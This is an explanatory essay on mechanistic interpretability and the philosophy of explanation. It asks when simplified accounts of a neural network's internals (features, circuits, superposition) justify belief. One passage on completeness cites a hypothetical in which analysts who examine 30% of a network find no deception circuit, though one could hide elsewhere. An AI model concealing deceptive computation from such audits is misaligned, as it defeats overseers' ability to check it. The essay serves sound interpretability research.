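# When a simplified account of a neural network's internals justifies belief

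## What a simplified account claims, and what would justify believing it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The systems that write text, label photographs and suggest computer code are neural networks. Their developers choose how the arithmetic is arranged and the procedure that tunes it, but nobody writes down the steps the finished network takes to reach an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps by examining the network's internals.

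Researchers in the field usually produce simplified accounts. A simplified account is an intelligible description of how a network produces some behaviour, but it leaves out or distorts part of what happens inside the network. Examples include "this neuron detects V shapes" and "this circuit copies the name that was not repeated". How far anyone should believe such an account depends on exactly what it claims and what the researchers have checked.

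### What a network computes

A network that continues a piece of text takes as input the text so far, split into words or word fragments called tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. The numbers pass through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. With that rule, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 4 computes 6 − 4 and passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and it passes on 0. The number a unit produces on a given input is its activation. The activations of one layer are the input to the next, and the last layer produces the output, here a probability for every token that could come next.

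The weights start out random. In training, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the network tries to predict the next word trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely. A large language model, the kind of network behind text assistants, can have billions or even trillions of weights. Researchers can read every weight and record every activation on any input. But these numbers, the article notes, "don't add up to an explanation", and they are little help in predicting what the network will do with a new prompt.

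### Neurons, features and circuits

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), getting from the numbers to an explanation takes three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Neurons are the natural parts to try, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition*, it would be very convenient if each neuron responded to one clean property of the input, such as the colour red.

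Researchers therefore also look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that someone takes to stand for one concept. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each of many neurons, and the feature's value on an input is how strongly the activations match those weights. Under this definition of a feature, researchers still have to find out whether it affects behaviour connected with its concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition that requires this effect.

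The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions (in effect, a layer's dimensions are its neurons). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours stored in two dimensions. The colours can be drawn as arrows of length 1 on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart. If only red is stored, the reading along each arrow is 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer exactly. If red and green are stored together, each reads 0.5, half its proper value. If all three are stored, the arrows cancel and the result looks the same as storing nothing. Interference is this effect of one feature on another's reading. The scheme works only while features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

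Recovering the features also depends heavily on how one reads the values back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two sparse features share a single dimension, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer, while any purely linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

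Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that they had trained for the purpose, and conjectured that ordinary networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. For large language models Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise without any shortage of room. Give two features two neurons, but set the feature directions at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons now respond to both features, although the features are at right angles and never interfere. (Researchers also dispute how widespread polysemantic neurons are and what they show.)

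If superposition does hold, one might hope to unpack the features again, and the main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols, it looks for

h ≈ Dz,

where h is the list of activations, each column of D is the direction of one dictionary feature, and z holds the features' values, nearly all of them zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the sizes of the values in z. The penalty pushes most values to zero. A person or a language model then inspects the passages on which a feature's value is highest and writes a label for it. The label is one more hypothesis. Nor does a crop of sensible-looking features confirm superposition, because, as Barez and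 colleagues point out, the method can find interpretable features where there is no superposition at all.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Its parts may be neurons, features from a sparse autoencoder, or larger components such as attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

### Why an account leaves things out

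A complete list of a network's weights is a perfectly accurate description of it, but no one can follow it. A person can follow an account with perhaps a few dozen parts, so unless the network is tiny, the account has to leave most of it out. Barez and colleagues call the translation into human terms "inherently lossy". They add that nobody knows how much is lost, because measuring the loss would require understanding the original computation, and people want an account because they don't understand it.

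The following example is invented, but it resembles a more complex bracket-counting circuit that *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes in a real network. Suppose a small network completes computer code, in which every opening bracket needs a closing one, and a research team offers this account of how it works. Unit A responds to brackets. Unit B keeps a tally, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. Unit C checks the tally when an expression ends and, if it is above zero, makes a closing bracket the likely next token.

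The account can depart from the network in three ways, which call for different treatment. The first is omission. The team doesn't mention the network's 5,000 other units or say how unit C detects the end of an expression. An omission doesn't make the rest of the account false, but it may hide something important. The second is approximation. The team describes B's tally as 0, 1, 2, 3 when the activations are 0.1, 0.9, 2.2 and 2.8. For an approximation, one can state the size of the error and ask whether it ever changes the output.

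A simplified account can also be false. Suppose the team describes unit A as a switch that is either on or off, when its activation weakens steadily as the file gets longer. This description is wrong about the kind of thing A is, so adding a margin of error would not make it true. If the team knows about the weakening and leaves it out to show more clearly how the tally works, the falsehood is an idealisation, like a physicist treating gas molecules as having no volume. If the team does not know, it is a mistake. The wording may be the same in both cases, so readers need to know which it is and over what range of file lengths the falsehood is harmless.

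### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who puts forward the bracket account might be claiming any of the following.

1. The account summarises the behaviour already recorded. In the team's log of 1,000 snippets of code, the tally rule gives the network's actual output in 970.
2. The account predicts behaviour not yet seen. The rule will do about as well on snippets that nobody has run.
3. The parts of the account correspond to parts of the network that cause the behaviour. Units A, B and C exist, and the closing brackets appear because of what these units do.
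4. The account is complete. Nothing outside A, B and C contributes to the closing of brackets.

Researchers can easily mistake a summary of recorded behavior for a prediction of new behavior. Suppose every snippet in the log fits on one line. The rule "close whatever is open when the line ends" then matches the log as well as the tally rule does, and only code that runs over several lines can tell the two rules apart. A predictive claim also needs to state the range of inputs it covers. Success on short files is little evidence of success on files with ten thousand tokens, or on brackets inside comments.

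Good predictions do not show that the parts are real. Consider a second network that keeps no tally, but searches for each opening bracket's partner and closes any bracket that lacks one. The two networks behave identically on all code in which no closing bracket comes before its opening bracket, so no number of correct predictions on such code could show which network the team has. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that networks with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations.

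Finding out what causes a network's behaviour requires an intervention, which means changing an internal activation and observing what happens to the output. For example, the team might raise B's activation from one to two and see whether the network now writes an extra closing bracket. Only observing B gives weaker evidence, because its activation could track bracket depth perfectly even if no later part of the network used it. Shi and colleagues note that a feature that is well described in words need not be one the network uses. Faithfulness is the degree to which an account matches what inside the network causes the behaviour, as measured by a stated test. The definition includes the test because different tests can give different degrees of faithfulness for the same account.

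Completeness is a stronger claim still. A, B and C might suffice for every snippet in the log while a separate group of units handles brackets inside comments, or stays idle until something disables B. Barez and colleagues warn against treating a circuit that suffices on the test examples as complete, since it may miss redundant pathways and unusual cases. A complete account of bracket-closing may ignore how the network writes French, but it must include everything involved in closing brackets, and it is hard to show that nothing is missing by accumulating examples. Much safety reasoning would have to rest on claims of completeness. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, analysts examine 30% of a network's computations and report finding no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%.

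The list runs from the least to the most ambitious claim, but an account need not meet the claims in that order. A, B and C might be real causes of the closing brackets but only a few of many, so the account would describe real parts of the network and still predict its behaviour badly. Shi and colleagues instead use six levels for claims about features, from a feature's mere presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to meet some other practical goal. That definition combines prediction with mechanism, which is a reasonable aim for the field, but it is safer to judge the evidence for each separately because a team can have either without the other.

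### How much a passed test is worth

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that the same evidence would have been less likely if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds: odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim mean a probability of 75%. When an account passes a test,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false).

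The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the account is true before and after the test. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which true accounts pass the test divided by the rate at which false ones do.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that the bracket account is true start at 1 to 1, and the team runs a test that 90% of true accounts pass. If 80% of false accounts also pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, so a pass raises the odds only to 1.125 to 1, and the probability from 50% to about 53%. If 5% of false accounts pass, a pass raises the odds to 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. The two results differ only because the second test is harder for a false account to pass.

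Failing the easy test would have been more informative than passing it. True accounts fail it 10% of the time and false ones 20%, so a failure halves the odds that the account is true. Each pass multiplies the odds by 1.125, so ten independent passes would raise even odds only to about 3.2 to 1, and ten more snippets of the same sort as the first are hardly independent. The result also depends on the starting odds. An account that began at 1 to 99, as one guess among many, would be at 18 to 99 after passing the stricter test, still more likely false than true.

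The pass rate for false accounts is hard to estimate because "false" covers every rival explanation, from absurd ones that fail immediately to close competitors that nearly always pass. A test on well-formed code, for example, has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between the tally account and the partner-search account, so it doesn't change their relative odds. Researchers seldom know the overall pass rate, but they can get some idea of it from a null model, a system known to lack the claimed structure, such as a network with random weights. If the same method yields an equally convincing account of the null model, false accounts can easily pass the test.

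An idealised account contains a deliberate falsehood, so read literally it is false, and no test result can raise the odds of a statement already known to be false. Philosophers disagree about whether such an account can still explain anything. The rule for updating odds still applies if we use it on a definite claim, such as that the tally rule predicts the output on files under a given length, or that unit B causes the closing brackets. The same experiment can have quite different likelihood ratios for different claims. Correct predictions on new code may be strong evidence that the tally rule predicts the output but almost no evidence that unit B exists.

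An account that seems to explain a network's behaviour produces a feeling of understanding, which is easily mistaken for evidence that the account is true. A tidy false account can produce this feeling about as readily as a true one, so the feeling's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Barez and colleagues complain that the field pays more attention to whether explanations are understandable than to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

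## Philosophical arguments on whether simplified explanations can support belief

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes an explanation worth believing. Some say it must account for many observations with few ideas, and others say it must identify causes. They also disagree about whether people can gain understanding from explanations that contain deliberate falsehoods, as simplified accounts of neural networks often do.

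### Explanation as organisation

Philip Kitcher's unificationism holds that a science explains by deriving as many facts as it can from as few patterns of argument as it can. Newton's mechanics explains a great deal because one way of reasoning about forces covers falling stones, tides and the orbits of planets. On this view, a derivation whose pattern applies to nothing else explains little, however neat it is. An account of one component in a network is therefore stronger if the same kind of component turns up in accounts of other behaviours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. There is evidence that language networks reuse them in many tasks.

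The best-known objection to unificationism concerns the direction of explanation. One can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, or the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Kitcher replied that science already explains the heights of objects by how they came to be made, so deriving height from shadows would add another pattern of argument for no gain. His conclusion is right, but his reason seems to be wrong. The shadow fails to explain the height because the pole would be just as tall if the shadow were shorter. Networks are full of regularities that also run both ways. If two units always rise and fall together, one can compute either from the other, but one can't tell from economy whether one unit drives the other or a third drives both.

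Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, takes up the related question of when a pattern in data is real and when it only seems to be. His example is six small pictures, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gives five black bars. It then changed some dots at random, from 1% of them in the cleanest picture to 50% in the worst. Listing every dot in a picture always takes 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer). The picture can also be described as "five black bars, with the following exceptions". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of it.

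Information theory shows how the saving shrinks as the noise grows. If a fraction p of the dots are exceptions, an ideal code needs about 900 × H(p) bits to say which, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits with 1% noise, 422 with 10%, and 730 with 25%. In each case, the list plus a short statement of the pattern still takes fewer than 900 bits. At 50% noise, the exceptions alone take the full 900 bits, so mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description. By this test the bars are no longer there, even though the same program printed them.

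A pattern can be real and still have many exceptions. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a complicated pattern that is wrong 5% of the time. Both make money. Which pattern is better depends on how much errors cost and how much work the predictions take. Dennett thinks two rival patterns can be equally real, with no further fact that decides between them.

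Another of Dennett's examples comes close to the situation of someone who has every weight of a network, because nothing in the system is hidden. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict a large configuration with far less computation than someone who works out each cell, but the predictions hold only "usually", since stray cells can break a glider up. Dennett wouldn't call gliders an illusion just because the rule of the game refers only to cells.

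This gives only limited support to an account of a network's parts. Dennett shows that nearly the same bars can come from a quite different process, which starts with dots clustered loosely around five columns, then repeatedly picks small groups of dots and turns each group to its majority colour. He says it can be rational to go on describing the result as bars even with good evidence about which process made it. So, as with the two bracket networks, finding a real pattern in behaviour is not enough to identify what produces it. Dennett does hold that anyone who finds a predictive pattern has found a causal power, which can be tested by changing things and watching what follows. But that power might belong to the system as a whole. His opponent Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if a matching pattern exists among structures in the brain. Researchers who make claims about particular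 units need the same kind of evidence about structures inside the network.

Dennett's test also admits many patterns. McAllister points out that empirical data exhibit many patterns, and asks how anyone could tell which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice complicates Dennett's idea that a high-level model is a compressed record of its target's behaviour. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. An interpretation that needed a separate entry for every state of the network would fail, because the order would be in the entries rather than in the network.

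### Explanation by causes

James Woodward's interventionism directly addresses the flagpole case. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X that affects Y only through X would change Y. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole. On this view, we explain something by showing what would have happened if things had been different.

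Chirimuuta, in *Prediction vs. Understanding*, discusses neural networks that neuroscientists use to predict how brain cells respond. Such a network can predict how a cell would have responded if the animal had seen another picture, although nobody can write down the relationship the network has learned. The network explains the cell's response if an explanation only has to answer what-if questions correctly, but not if it must also spell out how the response depends on the picture. Chirimuuta leaves open which standard is right.

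For someone explaining the network itself, the main difficulty is that changing almost any unit in a densely connected network changes the output a little, so almost every unit counts as a cause. An interventionist claim is therefore informative only when it gives the size of the effect, which output changed, and what the researchers changed the unit from and to. An effect on the output also doesn't settle what a unit represents. If raising unit 12 makes the answer "cat" more likely, unit 12 might respond to whiskers, fur or living-room carpets.

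Carl Craver and others think an explanation should describe a mechanism, not just a cause and its effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. Craver distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which describe parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed, from how-actually explanations, which describe the parts that do produce it. The tally and partner-search accounts of bracket-closing are both how-possibly explanations until someone examines the network's internals. Kaplan and Craver add a mapping condition, which requires the parts of a mechanistic explanation to correspond to parts of the system, and the dependencies between them to correspond to causal relations in it. Chirimuuta notes that the networks in her cases fail this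 condition as explanations of the brain, because their units were never meant to correspond to anything in it.

If an explanation had to include every detail of the system, the only explanation of a network would be its list of weights. Williams and colleagues argue that this much detail isn't needed, because mechanisms nest inside one another. For example, the firing of a nerve cell is a simple activity in an explanation of a circuit, but it has its own mechanism in the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic, and which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. This seems right, but once researchers have chosen a level, whether the parts do what the account says doesn't depend on what they want to know.

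### Whether a falsehood can explain

The mapping condition seems to count against idealisations, which by definition correspond to nothing in the system. The usual example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. The theory behind it treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and do not attract one another, although no such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation corrects some of these assumptions and is more accurate over a wider range, but a student who has learnt only the simpler law plausibly understands gases better than before.

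Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions felicitous falsehoods. Nobody has to believe them for them to be useful, because their role is to make some feature of real gases easier to see. Michael Strevens gives them a more specific role, which is to indicate what makes no difference. Setting the volume of the molecules to zero indicates that their size is irrelevant to the relation between pressure and volume in a thin gas. If Strevens is right, the student has learnt something true from a false assumption.

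His reading does not fit every case, since scientists also idealise away factors that matter. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) retells Angela Potochnik's example of vampire bats. A bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. Biologists use a model to explain how such sharing could evolve. In the model, each bat gains in the long run by returning favours, and the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Potochnik argues that these false assumptions about the population are needed because many causal patterns affect bats' behaviour, and the assumptions suppress the rest so that reciprocity stands out. Her position seems too permissive, since a researcher with a mistaken account could also say that it suppresses everything except the pattern of interest. One would want independent evidence that the pattern exists.

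Kareem Khalifa replies to all three that understanding still requires an explanation's central claims to be at least approximately true. Chirimuuta sets out two forms of this reply in a 2018 draft, *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*. Either the idealised explanation as a whole is close enough to the truth, or it contains a true part that does the explaining. She objects to the first that "approximately true" means nothing without an agreed margin of error, since one can approximate any curve with a straight line without the line being nearly right. She takes the second more seriously. If nature really contains a pattern beneath the noise, as Dennett's pictures do, it is natural to say that an idealised model gives understanding because it is true of that pattern.

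The dispute matters less for deciding what to believe than its length suggests, because none of these philosophers thinks anyone should believe that molecules have no volume. They disagree about whether understanding comes from the true part of the explanation or from the whole. Khalifa's version is the easiest to apply to a network because it requires researchers to state which of their claims are central and how inaccurate each may be.

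Bas van Fraassen argues that science requires only that we accept a theory, which means working with it and believing that what it implies about observable things is correct. Believing the theory would also mean holding that its unobservable entities exist. He considers simplicity and explanatory power practical reasons for using a theory that do not make it more likely to be true. His critics answer that a theory's success would be a remarkable coincidence if the theory were false. Van Fraassen replies that the success of our theories is unsurprising because scientists discard the ones that fail. His reply raises a concern for researchers who try many accounts of a network and publish the one that fits, since this selection could explain the fit even if the account is false.

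Van Fraassen draws the line between the observable and the unobservable at what the unaided senses can detect. That line suits a computer program poorly, because researchers can read every activation exactly. A more useful line would separate the activations from the features that researchers posit to make sense of them, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares to subatomic particles. One could then accept a feature as a good summary of the activations without believing that the network uses it. But a network differs from the distant or invisible objects that made van Fraassen cautious, because researchers can change any of its activations. Doubt about whether the network uses a feature therefore need not be permanent.

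J. D. Trout argues that the feeling of understanding is poor evidence because much of it comes from overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to regard an outcome as predictable once one knows it. Henk de Regt replies that the understanding scientists value is a skill, not a feeling. A theory is intelligible to people who can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. This is a fair reply, and it suggests asking people who say they understand a network to predict what it will do next.

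### What philosophers have made of explanations of AI

Fleisher applies the argument about idealisation to methods that explain a network by building a simpler model of it. His main example is LIME. To explain why a network refused a loan, for instance, LIME fits a simple linear equation that imitates the network's decisions on similar applications, then identifies which items, such as the ratio of debt to income, carry the most weight. Fleisher reports that critics call the result a rationalisation.

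1. The explanation does not compute the same function as the network.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different answer.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore such explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

He grants the first two premises but rejects the third, because people learn from the ideal gas law even though it has the same two defects. He offers three signs that a misrepresentation is an idealisation rather than a plain error: it makes the explanation simple enough to follow, it indicates which features make no causal difference, and it focuses attention on a particular causal pattern.

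This defeats the objection in principle, because being false in places does not disqualify an explanation. It helps much less in judging a particular explanation. Simplicity is one of Fleisher's signs, but every rationalisation is simple too. The other two signs are informative only if one already knows what makes a difference in the network, which is usually what the explanation was supposed to reveal. The comparison with the gas law is also too favourable to LIME, since physicists know under what conditions the law breaks down. Fleisher acknowledges that his signs are defeasible and that Mittelstadt and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison with scientific models. He also holds that an applicant who is told that a low income was the reason for a refusal has received a genuine justification only if income did drive the decision. An idealisation can therefore serve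 that purpose only if it is accurate about what drove the decision.

Chirimuuta's cases are about brains, but they bear on how much a readable account of a network can be expected to predict. For decades, neuroscientists used equations they wrote by hand to infer intended arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. Her 2018 draft describes one such equation. It assumes that each cell fires most for movement in one preferred direction and less, along a cosine curve, as the movement turns away from it, and that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Chirimuuta reports that researchers now believe both assumptions are false. The neural networks that have overtaken such models predict far better outside simple laboratory conditions, but nobody can see at a glance what they imply, the way one still can with the equation.

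She argues that the trade-off will last. Even if someone recovered the full equation inside a trained network, it would be non-linear and have so many terms that a scientist could not see from it how changing one term affects the output. She expects the same of any system with complicated non-linear dependencies that simple functions fit badly, though she says the trade-off is not universal. If she is right about such systems, a short account of a large network will often predict it poorly, and good prediction will require an account that few people can follow. This is a forecast about how well compression works, and a network whose behaviour depended on a few large regularities would be an exception.

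Williams and colleagues are more hopeful about what philosophy can contribute, and they mostly offer distinctions, such as that between the vehicle of a representation and its content. Researchers use "feature" both for a vehicle inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for content in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. What contents a network represents and which vehicles carry them are separate questions that need different evidence. Williams and colleagues also dispute the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. Larger sparse autoencoders often split one feature into several finer ones, and researchers tend to treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the correct set. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no correct set, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction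 and intervention.

### Standards written for interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with that last point, or at least their view requires a definite target. They hold that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations, and that a human explanation is good to the extent that it matches this one. They formally define an explanation as explanatorily faithful to a network, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the activations it yields at each layer closely match the network's own. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs. The tally account and the partner-search account might be equally faithful in behaviour, but at most one could match the bracket network layer by layer.

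The definition specifies what has to match but leaves the user to decide how closely. Most accounts in the field describe a handful of units and yield no activations for the rest, so the user must also decide how to handle these gaps before scoring an account at every layer. An account could also match the activations of a unit that has no effect on anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this last case with separate conditions, under which an explanation in mechanistic interpretability is valid only if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities within it, gives a step-by-step causal chain and yields testable predictions.

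They propose choosing among valid explanations by their explanatory virtues, properties they take to be reliable indicators of truth. They draw these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science and define most of them mathematically. In the table, E is the explanation, x the data at hand, xᵢ a single observation and k a measure of complexity.

| Virtue | What it measures | Formula or test |
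|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fit to the data at hand | P(x if E) |
| Descriptiveness | Fit to the observations one at a time | Sum of log P(xᵢ if E) |
| Co-explanation | Fit to the observations together, beyond the fit to each | log P(x if E) minus descriptiveness |
| Fruitfulness | Fit to data not available when the explanation was made | P(new data if E) |
| Prior | Plausibility given background theory | P(E if the background theory is true) |
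| Precision | How narrowly the explanation confines the possible data | Expected log P(x if E) |
| Power | The part of precision due to single observations | Expected descriptiveness |
| Unification | The part due to connections between observations | Precision minus power |
| Consistency | Freedom from contradiction | E implies no contradiction |
| Simplicity | Economy | Number of entities, length of description, or length of the shortest program |
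| Falsifiability | Exposure to refutation | Clear, testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | Resistance to patching | E is at a local maximum of log P(x if E) − k(E) |
| Lawfulness | Use of general principles about networks | Judged case by case |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. An account is hard to vary if every small change makes it worse. To take an example with invented figures, suppose an account of a neuron gives one surprising response a probability of 1/8. Adding the clause "except in photograph 412" raises that probability to 1, which improves the log fit by 3 bits. If the clause takes 10 bits to write, the account's total score (fit minus length) falls by 7 bits. They think sparse autoencoders do poorly by this standard, since researchers can enlarge the dictionary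 or let more features be active without a clear justification. Circuit accounts do better on causes but worse on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom ask how it relates to the others.

Mathematical definitions of explanatory virtues make comparing explanations less subjective, but a higher score on one virtue does not always mean a better explanation. For example, suppose two units are always both on or both off, each state half the time. An account that predicts only this gives each single reading a probability of 1/2 and the pair a probability of 1/2, where independent readings would have 1/4, so it scores 1 bit for co-explanation. An account that correctly predicts every reading with certainty scores zero, because the connection between the units adds nothing to its predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that there are several measures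 of simplicity, that these can rank explanations differently, and that the field has not settled on one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether theoretical virtues such as simplicity indicate truth at all. Van Fraassen would say that fit to new data is evidence that an account is adequate to the data, and that simplicity is a convenience. This view has some force for neural networks, because training selects weights for performance and does not guarantee a result that is simple by human standards. One can still have good reason to prefer the simpler of two accounts, because it has fewer adjustable parts with which to fit the data by luck. That reason supports the claim that the account will predict well, but does not directly support the claim that the network works as the account describes.

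### Truth about the network and truth about the world

Scientists sometimes use a network to learn about something else, such as a disease or the climate. For these cases, Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the network from the network's reliability, meaning agreement between its predictions and what happens in the world. They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable network does not show how the world works.

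Their reason is that one computes reliability from outcomes and faithfulness from the network alone, so neither calculation uses information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Suppose a network identifies a plant disease from photographs of leaves, never makes a mistake, and demonstrably relies on V-shaped notches along the edge. The notches might be damage that the disease causes, or they might be the marks of an insect that prefers sick plants. The network would be equally reliable and the explanation equally faithful in both cases, but only in the first would the explanation tell a botanist anything about how the disease damages leaves.

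This is close to what Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, which Fleisher summarizes as our ignorance of the link between the network's components and the features of the world that it tracks. Evidence about the world has to come from outside the network, whether from established theory, similar systems whose structure is known, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of a network can suggest how the phenomenon might work, but only with some outside support, because otherwise we couldn't tell a promising hypothesis from an accident of the training data. They concede to their critics that reliability is enough for someone who only wants predictions.

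Their argument limits what one may infer about leaves, diseases or climates, but it does not weaken claims about the network itself, where the goal is a faithful explanation.

### The positions applied to "this neuron detects V shapes"

Suppose researchers study one neuron in a network that sorts photographs. In this invented example, the neuron is active on 200 of 1,000 test photographs, and the rule "active if the photograph contains a V shape" is wrong for 50 of the 1,000. Each position would require something different before anyone believed this account.

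| Position | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Kitcher | The same idea also shortens the accounts of other neurons or behaviours |
| Dennett | The rule and its exceptions take less space than the list of responses |
| Woodward | Changing the neuron's activation, and nothing else directly, changes a stated output |
| Craver | Known earlier units make the neuron respond to Vs, and known later units use the result |
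| Strevens | Whatever the account leaves out, such as colour or size, makes no difference |
| Elgin, Potochnik | The simplification brings out a feature that the neuron has and that matters for a stated purpose |
| Khalifa | The central claim is true within a stated margin |
| van Fraassen | For acceptance, correct predictions of the responses; belief in a V feature is optional |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The activations that the account yields closely match the real ones |

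Dennett's requirement is easy to meet. A plain list of responses takes 1,000 bits. Listing the rule's 50 exceptions takes about 286 bits, which leaves plenty of room to define a V. A rival rule, "active if two lines meet at less than 60 degrees", is wrong about 60 photographs. Listing those exceptions takes about 327 bits, so the rival rule describes a real pattern too. The two rules agree on most photographs, and Dennett's test doesn't require us to choose between them.

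Beating the plain list can even be too easy. Suppose the neuron is active on only 20 of the 1,000 photographs and the V rule is still wrong about 50. The V rule needs 286 bits, compared with 1,000 for the plain list. But the rule "never active" is wrong about only 20 photographs and needs about 141 bits. The V rule's 95% accuracy is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the neuron is active.

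The causal positions raise a question about the word "detects". If researchers draw a V on a blank picture and the neuron becomes active, they have shown that V shapes cause the neuron's activity. If they then silence the neuron and the network sorts every photograph as before, they have found no sign that the neuron's activity causes anything. Dennett's pattern survives this result untouched. Does the neuron detect Vs? In the sense in which a puddle detects rain, yes. In the sense that Williams and colleagues give to representation, where a component's function is to carry information that drives appropriate behaviour, there is so far no reason to think so. (How to silence a neuron properly, and what else can go wrong, are experimental matters.)

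Their distinction between vehicle and content also helps, because researchers may know exactly which neuron they are studying without knowing whether it represents V shapes, sharp corners or birds' beaks. If nearly all the beaks in the photographs look like Vs, the recorded responses won't show which. Philosophers disagree about what determines content. If it is determined by what usually causes the neuron's activity, researchers should test the neuron on Vs that are not beaks. If it depends on what the network does with the signal, they should find out whether the neuron pushes the output towards "bird".

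Suppose, finally, that the activation ranges from 0 to 8, rather than being simply on or off, and is highest for narrow Vs. "Detects V shapes" is then an idealisation. Strevens would allow it if later units respond in the same way to an activation of 3 as to one of 8, but not otherwise. Khalifa would ask how large an error the researchers permit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would score the account poorly until it included the effect of the angle. Strevens's test is the most useful for someone deciding whether to trust the network with photographs of road signs, because it is about what the simplification changes.

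### What argument alone cannot settle

Several of these disputes depend on facts that no philosopher has supplied. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that simple, unifying explanations of networks are more likely to be true, while van Fraassen would deny that simplicity is evidence of truth. For networks, at least, researchers could gather evidence by taking cases where the algorithm is known independently, identifying which explanations people preferred for virtues such as simplicity, and counting how often those explanations were correct.

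Philosophical argument alone cannot settle whether simplified accounts of large networks are possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the principle is true. That is a reason to hope it is true, but not evidence that it is. Chirimuuta's trade-off is a reason to doubt the principle, but she drew it from two kinds of neuroscience model. Neither side can show by reasoning alone that its case applies to a particular language network.

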